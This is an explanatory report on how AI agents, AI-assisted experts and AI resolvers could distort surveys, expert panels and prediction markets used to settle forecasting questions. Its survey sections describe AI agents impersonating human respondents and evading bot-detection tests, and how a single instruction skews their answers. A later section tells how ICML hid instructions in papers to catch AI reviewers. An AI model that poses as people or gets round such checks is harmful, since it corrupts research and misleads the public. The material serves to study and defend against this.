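The answers also suited the personas. Agents posing as people who hadn't finished high school got 30% of US state capitals right, and those posing as people with a postgraduate degree got 95.5%. Westwood acknowledges that the overall average of 74.8% was too high for a real sample, but a researcher would struggle to see that from any single questionnaire.

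One added sentence telling the agent to favour the Republicans raised the share choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 from 38% to 97%. A sentence telling it to favour the Democrats cut the share to 1%. The personas still reported about the same mix of parties, so a pollster who checked only that mix would not have noticed the change. Even without such instructions, the agent's answers leaned towards the result a study seemed designed to find. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy, and the agent's answers favoured the expected result by 22 percentage points more than people's answers had in the original study. Agents might exaggerate in the same way in a survey that was obviously about AI harms.

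To save time, Westwood mostly sent the questions straight to the model instead of through a live survey page, and demonstrated the complete process separately. The study doesn't estimate how many agents are taking real surveys.

### How few false answers change a poll

Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average sample of 1,599, and calculated how many false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. The number ranged from 10 to 52.

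Those polls were very close, but the arithmetic is similar for any narrow majority. Suppose that 780 of 1,500 people, or 52%, say yes to some question, and somebody adds 60 false "no" answers. There are still 780 people saying yes, but the total is now 1,560, so the result is exactly 50%. The false answers make up less than 4% of the new total. In general, if a fraction *f* of all the answers are false and they all say no:

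Recorded share = true share × (1 − *f*)

The poll's margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a two-point change wouldn't look suspicious, but it could decide a forecasting question about whether a majority says yes. False answers are less likely to decide a question that requires a large change. To push a result from 65% to 55%, they would have to make up 15% of the total.

Most people who cheat on surveys want the payment and don't care about the result. Their agents could still distort a measure of harm, because chatbots do some things better than people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test in which three chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all of a study's measures of answer quality. Suppose Americans' average score on the news test falls from 65% in 2026 to 50% in 2030, but agents scoring 90% supply 15% of the 2030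 answers. The recorded average is 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 90% = 56%. The recorded fall is nine points instead of fifteen, so a question that requires a ten-point fall resolves No. People who pasted the headlines into a chatbot to finish sooner would have the same effect.

### Nine agents and 3,242 people

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested agents that anyone can download or rent, whereas Westwood had to build one. Such an agent needs a language model and a framework, the software that shows the model a web page and carries out its clicks and typing. The researchers compared nine set-ups. Three were fully open, with a free model and a free framework running on the researchers' own computer. Two combined the free framework with a commercial model, and four were finished commercial products. Each set-up took the same survey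 about AI 40 times in early 2026. The researchers compared the results with answers from 3,242 people they had recruited in autumn 2025 through Prolific, a large survey platform.

Every agent set-up failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Instructions hidden from people exposed all five set-ups that used the free framework, in every run, but almost never exposed the commercial products. An automated bot score flagged two of the commercial products every time, and a record of pasted text identified the other two. One widely used traffic filter detected none of the agents. A researcher who used only one check would therefore remove some kinds of agent but leave others in the data.

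Free-text answers separated agents from people best. The researchers used a model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far each agent's average was from the human average. The median distance was 21.1 for the open set-ups, 16.9 for the mixed ones and 16.0 for the commercial products. The order was reversed for timing and other behaviour, where the open set-ups were closest to people.

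The text result is less useful than it first seems. The gap may be partly due to the text distance adding up many small differences, while the other distance is based on a single response time. A difference between averages can also show that a group of 40 answers is unusual without identifying which answer in a mixed sample came from an agent. And some of the human answers may have been written with chatbots, which some people on Prolific use.

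The fully open set-ups had no usage fees, so someone who already owns a computer with a powerful graphics card pays only for electricity. The other set-ups cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The researchers didn't train any model to imitate people or to evade their checks, so someone who did could probably do better.

### How common the agents are

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and in 1% or less on every other platform. The suspicious answers were also poor, more like those of old scripted bots than those of a modern chatbot. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger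 than the effect of agents.

Prolific funded this study and built its detector, and two of the researchers, including Gordon, work there. According to Retraction Watch, the detector caught all 125 surveys that agents completed in a pilot and flagged none of the 124 that humans completed. This is good evidence that it catches the five agents in the pilot, but not that it would catch one designed to avoid it. Westwood turned down an invitation to join the project and objects that outsiders can't test the detector. Publishing it would help cheats, so Prolific has a reason to keep it private, but readers then have to trust a company that sells survey answers.

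In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their materials and added a baseline of 211 people who took the survey in person. They began with 12 tests and kept the five that many commercial agents failed but very few of these people did. They counted any respondent who failed at least one of the five as possible AI.

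| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

These aren't direct estimates of how many respondents are agents. If every agent fails, and people online fail as often as people in person, then:

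Share of agents = (failure rate − 2.4%) / (100% − 2.4%)

This gives about 4% for Prolific, 18% for Qualtrics and 40% for MTurk. But the true shares are probably lower, because people at home can look up answers or paste in text, which nobody would do in front of a research assistant. That may be why Gordon and colleagues found far fewer. The samples are also small, and Prolific's rate isn't significantly different from the in-person rate.

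The true shares would be higher if some agents passed all five tests. To see how likely that was, Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the tests. A seventh designer, who knew the tests in advance, built an agent that passed the four it was meant to beat. However, that agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

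People who use chatbots to write their answers are a more common problem than agents. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) and found signs of AI-written text in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They found no agents. When they asked one group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use in that group. In a Prolific pilot reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something, but that is an upper limit on chatbot use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

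The damage also depends on the kind of question. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) removed suspicious responses from four of their own surveys. The multiple-choice results mostly stayed the same, while their reading of the free-text answers changed more. This is reassuring for forecasting questions, which nearly always use multiple-choice results, although agents are also easiest to spot in free text. Opinions about AI may be an exception. In Zhang and colleagues' study, respondents who failed the tests gave AI-written survey answers an average ethical rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Some who failed were probably real people who use AI and see nothing wrong with it, so removing everyone who failed would bias the result in the other direction.

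### Why capability isn't prevalence

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed much less than the study's title suggests. Completing a survey from a link doesn't show that an agent can join a panel, keep up a false identity for months and take many surveys without arousing suspicion. Platforms such as Prolific check devices and compare each member's behaviour over time, and Westwood didn't test agents against those checks. The critics also say that Westwood mixed up agents with people who get help from a chatbot, and withheld the code needed to check the findings. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild has advised Prolific.

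The point about panels is strong, and Westwood partly concedes it, writing that a manipulator would need accounts and that the panel would have to select them. The complaint about code is weaker, because Westwood says in a draft of the study that the code for generating answers is public and that only the scripts for submitting them are withheld, to prevent misuse.

Some of the evidence for AI agents in real survey data has also turned out to be weak. One group of researchers suspected bots in their Prolific data because of odd response times, but they acknowledge in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that such signs weren't enough to prove it. In earlier cases, the suspected bots were often people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes respondents who looked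 automated but were people abroad with little English, trying to earn money.

The expert-built agents suggest, for now, that evading good tests without knowing them is hard. They are better evidence than Westwood's advance reply to low estimates, which is that good agents would be too convincing to count. That may be true, but it is compatible with any number of good agents, including none.

Someone who wants to change a result cares less about profit. At $6.23 each, the 60 false answers in the earlier example would cost $374. Getting them into the poll would be harder. If a panel had 100,000 members and invited them at random, a manipulator would need to control about 3,800 accounts to supply 60 of 1,560 answers. On a marketplace where anyone can pick up an open survey, 60 accounts might be enough. Public consultations usually don't select respondents. Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now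 trying to sabotage public health policies*, quotes researchers who say they have documented the first large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation.

A forecaster answering a question that runs to 2030 has to guess how common AI agents will be then. Rilla and colleagues argue that free AI agents make today's figures a poor guide to future risk. Gordon, who thinks the present danger is small, told Retraction Watch that it was hard to predict even a couple of months ahead.

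### Panels, addresses, telephones and doorsteps

Anyone can volunteer for an opt-in online panel, and many panels let members take many surveys for small rewards. In a probability sample, the pollster chooses whom to ask, usually by picking addresses or telephone numbers at random. As Pew Research Center explains, someone who wants to cheat cannot volunteer for such a sample. Official household surveys have the same protection.

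Westwood thinks address-based and random telephone samples are probably immune to agents. That may be slightly too optimistic, because people recruited by address now often answer online. In a July 2026 survey of 3,488 members of its address-recruited panel, Pew Research Center interviewed only 126 by telephone. Any of the others could have let an agent answer for them, though one person could not easily have posed as 60 different respondents.

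| Type of sample | Exposure to agents | Cost | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in online panel | Ranges from low to high, depending on how the panel checks identities | Lowest | Has little meaning, because people volunteer |
| Address-based panel, mostly online | Low, but members could delegate | Higher, because recruitment is slow | 3% in Pew's July 2026 survey, counting refusals to join and members who left |
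| Telephone, random numbers | Low, though an AI voice could take the call | Higher, because interviewers need paying | Usually low, because many people ignore unknown callers |
| In person | Lowest | Highest, because interviewers also have to travel | Usually the highest, because interviewers can call again |

Gordon and colleagues found that survey panels which recruit their own members charge more but cost the least per usable answer. Gordon calls going back to in-person interviews alone "extremely regressive", because such samples are typically less diverse.

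At a 3% response rate, informative missingness can also make a survey get the direction of a trend wrong, even if no AI agents answer it. In a hypothetical example, 40% of adults distrust public institutions, and 2% of them answer the survey, compared with 4% of everyone else. The survey records 25% distrust. By 2030 distrust has risen to 50%, but only 1% of the distrustful now answer, while the rate for everyone else is still 4%. The survey records 20% distrust, so trust appears to have improved. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population's age, education and other known traits, but this helps only to the extent that those traits predict distrust.

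### Changing the method breaks the trend

A forecasting question about change needs two comparable results. A pollster who discovers agents in an opt-in panel might reasonably switch to an address-based one, but the two methods can give very different results. In an example from Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*, 20% of people under 30 in an online opt-in poll said they believed the Holocaust was a myth, but the figure was 3% when Pew asked a random sample by mail. If the opt-in poll had been the baseline and the mail survey a follow-up a few years later, this false belief would appear to have almost vanished.

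The same thing can happen when a pollster keeps the panel and improves the screening. Opt-in polls needed screening long before agents existed. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found that bogus participants could shift approval ratings by several points. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three screening methods on the same 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Trap questions would have kept 9,151, an automated system 5,745, and a match with voter records 3,977. Screening generally improved the data, but no method reliably solved the problem, and matching with voter records made the results less accurate because it removed real people.

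Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that cheats can't prepare for them. This is good advice for a single survey, but in a repeated survey each new test may remove a different set of people. Westwood warns that harder tests could exclude people with less education or weaker English, who might also score differently on a test of news judgment.

Some pollsters may have a model predict people's answers instead of asking them. In *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), Kennedy warns that such systems can stereotype demographic groups and understate disagreement. A survey series that switched to them could show the public becoming more united even if it was as divided as before.

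Statisticians often join an old series to a new one by running both for a while and adjusting for the difference. That works if the difference is stable, but it will change if agents are becoming more common. Suppose an opt-in panel with no agents gives an average of 65% on the news test in 2026. In 2028 the same panel gives 62%, but an address-based survey gives 58%, because agents have begun to raise the panel's average. The pollster subtracts the four-point difference from the 2026 baseline, lowering it to 61%, and drops the panel. In 2030 the address-based survey gives 54%. The real fall since 2026 is 11 points, but the adjusted fall is only seven, so the question resolves No.

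Running both surveys from 2026 onward would avoid this, because the address-based result for 2030 would have its own baseline. The gap between the two surveys would also show roughly when the panel's results became unreliable.

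## Human judges who rely on AI

When surveys and datasets can no longer settle a question, a platform can ask experts to decide. By then, those experts may have used AI for years, which could make their verdicts less reliable in three ways. They might have lost skill through lack of practice. They might keep their skill but defer to an AI system that is wrong. Or they might all have asked the same model, in which case ten matching verdicts would provide little more evidence than one.

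### A panel that didn't last

In 2019 a small project called Parallel Forecast launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of researchers who volunteered to settle questions that were hard to resolve from published facts. Suppose someone in 2000 had asked whether, by 2020, a program would play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. The methods for this very probably existed by 2019, but nobody had bothered to build the program. The question would resolve No if read literally, but the council could instead judge whether somebody could have built the program.

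The council also offered to compare results from different benchmarks, interpret vague terms and say how promising a line of research looked. Any forecasting project could apply, and the organisers kept a database of verdicts. But the council seems to have stopped operating, with no published account of why or of how many questions it settled. A volunteer panel may not last long enough to resolve a question that runs to 2040. Verdicts from 2019 would be useful now because they would show how experts judged such questions before they had ChatGPT.

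### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

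The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

Something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start also had the largest fall, as one would expect if its first rate had been partly luck. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier.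 They may have become careless even when they had help, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they stopped. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval, though the two studies counted different growths.

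They also tested the doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably lost attention rather than skill, and a panel might recover by working without AI for a while before giving a verdict. But a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in unassisted detection even though its doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that studies of deskilling have differed too much in period, population and method to allow a firm conclusion.

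Spotting a polyp is also very different from deciding whether a country's courts have become less independent. The colonoscopy research provides a way to test for lost skill, but little evidence of how much skill a panel of political scientists would lose.

### Taking bad advice and refusing good advice

Experiments can measure deference more directly, because the experimenter can make the AI wrong on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise protected them only a little.

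People also miss some of the benefit of AI by ignoring good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

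The advice still improved accuracy overall. The results imply that it raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. A resolver can't assume the AI will be right as often on a question about whether AI has misled the public, where the AI's mistakes may be part of what the question is about.

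Berger and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a person and the AI had judged each case separately, with a second person breaking ties. This would have been 4.45 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and would have needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. But when the AI was wrong, separate judging did about 12 points worse than giving advice, because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. The second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. If the gains and losses stayed the same, separate judging would be better only if the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases.

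Results for more open-ended judgments are mixed but mostly encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises two randomised studies of doctors with access to GPT-4. One found no significant improvement in their diagnostic reasoning, and the other found a modest improvement in patient care tasks. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which AI assistants improved people's forecasts by 23% without making them less diverse. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which forecasts improved even when the assistant was told to be overconfident. People may therefore have gained from talking a question through as well as from copying a better answer.

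### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel's average is usually more accurate than a single judge because individual mistakes partly cancel out. They cancel less if the judges tend to be wrong on the same cases, which is called correlated error. If *n* judges are equally accurate, and *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors, then:

Effective number of independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

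The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent judges has error variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of *r* between each pair of judges' errors multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which has the same effect as dividing the number of judges by that amount.

Twenty judges whose errors have a correlation (*r*) of 0.1 are equivalent to about 6.9 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.9, and recruiting more would hardly help because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, or 2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, while three leading AI models averaged 0.77.

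If AI raised the correlation among 20 judges' errors from 0.1 to 0.5, each judge's typical error would have to shrink by almost half for their average to stay as accurate. Majority votes have a similar problem. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If all nine start copying an AI that is right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 80%, even though each judge has become more accurate.

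Judges who get better at finding the right answer will also agree more often, so growing agreement isn't a bad sign in itself. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, AI help made junior readers better at telling fractures from healthy hips, raising their average score from 0.735 to 0.818, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement among all five readers rose from 0.49 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. To tell improvement from copying the AI, someone has to know the right answers and check whether the remaining mistakes have become more alike.

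Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on Metaculus were copying AI, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the answers AI models later gave, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining AI effect wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that forecasters think independently, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the "after" forecasts dated from as early as February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long.

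### Peer review in 2025 and 2026

Machine-learning conferences are a larger source of evidence, because several experts judge each paper and some conferences publish their reviews. Just how many reviewers use AI is uncertain. Pangram, a company that sells a detector of AI-written text, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major conference, as fully AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with another one on about 600 of the conference's papers:

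| Classification | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person, refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Both detectors found signs of AI in more than half of the reviews. They disagreed about how often AI had written the entire review, which matters more for judging whether the reviewer had formed an opinion.

Another conference, ICML 2026, ran a randomised trial, which Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The organisers took papers whose authors accepted either policy on AI use and moved a random 10% of them to reviewers who weren't allowed to use AI. Reviewers of the rest could use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to evaluate the work. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy. Average scores, on a scale from 1 to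 6, were 3.31 and 3.32.

In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy said they had used it in a forbidden way. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers for any AI model reading them to include two unusual phrases in its output. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that this caught 506 reviewers.

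The trial therefore compared two policies, not reviewers with and without AI. Pangram classified 59% of the sampled reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37% for the others, so the ban changed how roughly one review in five was written. The effect of AI use itself could be nearly five times the measured difference between policies, but that would still be very small because the difference was a hundredth of a point. If AI had made the reviewers of each paper agree more, the papers' average scores should also have been more spread out under the looser policy, but their standard deviation was 0.72 under that policy and 0.74 under the ban.

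The written criticisms are more worrying. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used an AI model to list the problems each reviewer raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the review that lists fewer. At ICLR, it rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The average number of new problems that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46, although reviews did not list fewer problems.

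Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more in the problems they raised than unflagged pairs on the same paper. To check whether the matching model was responding to similar wording, Gusev had AI rewrite old human reviews from an outline of their points, which raised the overlap by only 0.9 points. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from AI and written them up themselves. The conference had also changed its form to ask for "critical weaknesses", which may have encouraged reviewers to name the same main faults. No human checked how the model had grouped the problems, so the evidence that AI makes reviewers more alike depends on an AI model's judgment.

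A resolution panel could have the same weakness. Its members might reach the same verdicts as before on most questions but miss the unusual evidence that one independent reader would have found.

### Getting used to a decline

Judges who don't use AI can also misjudge a slow harm if they forget what things were like before. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so the total loss seemed smaller than it was.

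Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues measured this in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked which once-abundant species were now depleted, the oldest fishers named five times as many as the youngest. The old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the young ones had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, although people they could have asked still remembered.

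Adults can also lose track of changes they have lived through. In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues compared more than two billion social media posts with local temperatures across the United States. People stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after repeated exposure, and what they considered normal seemed to depend on the weather from roughly two to eight years earlier. But the same temperatures still worsened their mood, so they hadn't simply adapted.

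Many forecasting questions run for about two to eight years. If a platform asked judges in 2035 whether public debate had become "much worse" since 2026, many might compare it with debate in 2030 instead. Younger judges might have no adult memory of 2026. Recruiting older judges would help only a little, since people can also remember the past as better than it was. It would be safer to save samples of debate from 2026 and have judges rate them alongside samples from 2035, without knowing which year each came from.

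### Testing the panel

No single test would find all of these problems:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge old cases with known answers, without AI | Lost skill | Lost skill, if judges remember the answers |
| Have a random half of the panel work without AI | Whether current AI use changes verdicts | Skill that both halves have already lost |
| Include some deliberately wrong AI suggestions | Deference | Deference to errors more subtle than the planted ones |
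| Compare judges' errors on known cases | Convergence | A bias that is the same for every judge and every case |
| Rate samples from different years with the dates hidden | Shifting baselines | Changes that left no trace in the samples |

Old cases need to be unpublished, because otherwise a judge who secretly used AI could find the answers. Organisers would also need about 200 independent judgments before a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, and another 200 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Twenty judges with ten cases each would produce 200 judgments, but these would be equivalent to far fewer independent ones if the judges make the same mistakes.

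The group without AI would need supervision. At ICML, reviewers broke the ban on AI even though some of them risked having their own papers rejected. Judges could work in a room with the documents and no internet connection, but a verdict that normally takes weeks of research would be hard to test this way.

Organisers also need results from before the period the question covers. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that the experimenters had inserted, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. If a panel did that badly in 2035, people might blame its reliance on AI, although the judges might have done no better in 2026.

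## AI systems as resolvers

Judges who consult AI still make the final decision. A platform could instead leave that decision to an AI resolver, a language model that usually has web search. It would cost far less than a panel of judges and have no money on the result. Most tests so far have used prediction markets, where the alternative may be a vote among anonymous people who have bet on the answer.

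### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, a crypto project whose token holders vote on what happened. Polymarket's *Resolution* describes the steps. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond, and if nobody does, it stands. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that too, token holders debate the evidence online for a day or two and then vote for about two days. They can choose one of the outcomes, declare it too early to decide, or split the payout equally. Whoever wins the dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's.

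*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the disputes in its data arose because someone had proposed an outcome too soon. Polymarket's guide says that anyone can propose an outcome, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that an updated version of UMA's system allows only approved participants to do so. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. OpenZeppelin, a firm that reviewed the code, describes how Polymarket's newer contracts connect to the updated version.

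A Polymarket spokeswoman said only 0.2% of markets go to a vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. But Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration by mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

A few large holders dominate the voting. *SoK* (2025), a review of decentralised prediction markets, reports that in October 2025 the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes. The top 13 controlled more than 65%, which is enough to pass a result. Chepkova summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. One voter who admitted to having such a stake said the only alternative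 was "morons with no conflict of interest".

UMA also penalises voters on the losing side, so each voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote. This works when the facts are obvious, because everyone expects everyone else to vote for the truth. But *SoK* explains that if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, other voters may be afraid to vote honestly.

Liu and colleagues point out that nobody independently checks the result of the vote. In March 2025 a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. It resolved Yes, although there was no deal. Liu and colleagues suggest letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to check it. If the reviewer agreed, the voters responsible would lose tokens, which would go to the traders they had harmed. The tokens needed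 to control a vote would also have to be worth at least as much as a cheat could gain from it. These measures would make bribery unprofitable, but they wouldn't help if the reviewer's evidence was bad.

Token holders can also vote almost unanimously for an answer that doesn't match what happened. In June 2026, 98.6% of the voting power supported No on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The Defiant (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Evidence of a slow harm could easily arrive years after a deadline.

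### An edited map and a late website update

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes two other failures in 2025 that came from the named sources, not from the voters. One market, on control of territory in Ukraine, was to resolve from a particular online map of the war, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Another was on when the US government shutdown would end, according to the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its website until the 13th, so traders who had correctly chosen the 12th lost.

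An AI resolver that followed the same rules would have read the same map and website. If the rules had allowed other sources, either an AI or a human could probably have found the right date for the end of the shutdown in any newspaper. The mistake was relying on one page that a single person could change or forget to update.

More sources don't help if the rules don't specify which to believe. When Venezuela's government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner of a presidential election, the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A market on the election could have followed the official result or the consensus of credible reporting. An AI system could have summarised both accounts well, but someone would still have had to decide which one to use. A resolver would have faced the same choice between Argentina's official inflation rate and other estimates.

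### Fixing the judge in advance

In his article on AI judges, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes that before trading opens, the creator of a market should choose a specific version of a language model, write the exact prompt and list the sources the model can use. The creator would record these choices on a blockchain, where nobody could quietly change them later. Traders could read them and stay out of the market if they didn't like them. When the market was due to be resolved, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who got paid.

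The strongest argument for using an AI system as a resolver is that nobody could reinterpret the rules after seeing who would profit. The US Treasury's formula for a missing price index had the same advantage. A model also can't take bribes or place its own bets. To change its answer, a cheat would have to corrupt several sources or tamper with its training data long before the market existed, and both are harder than editing one map.

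Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for predictable ones. That protects the traders, but not people who read the price as a forecast. If a model detected 70% of real events and wrongly reported 2% of the others, like the faulty source in the earlier example, the fair price for an event that traders think is 30% likely would be about 22% (30% × 70% + 70% × 2%).

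Hall complains that when the resolution process is bad, prices start to reflect traders' beliefs about how the question will be resolved. A model with predictable faults has the same effect. Readers who knew both of the model's error rates could work back to 30%, but nobody knows those rates for a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet.

a16z crypto is part of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets, and Hall works with its research lab. The firm could benefit if prediction markets grew, so readers should be careful with the article's optimism about accuracy. However, Hall recommends trying AI judges on low-stakes markets first and having people oversee which models to trust, which is sensible whoever suggests it.

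### What the tests measured

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions that AI wrote in autumn 2025 and resolved the following January. The subjects included court cases, hurricanes and government policy. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question separately. The three disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer.

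An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were answers to questions the system should have voided. The estimated error rate is about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

These questions were unusually suitable for AI to resolve. The researchers started with about 14,000 questions and kept only those that passed several AI checks. For one check, an AI agent had to judge that the question could "very certainly" be resolved automatically. A question about whether public debate had become worse would probably have failed that check.

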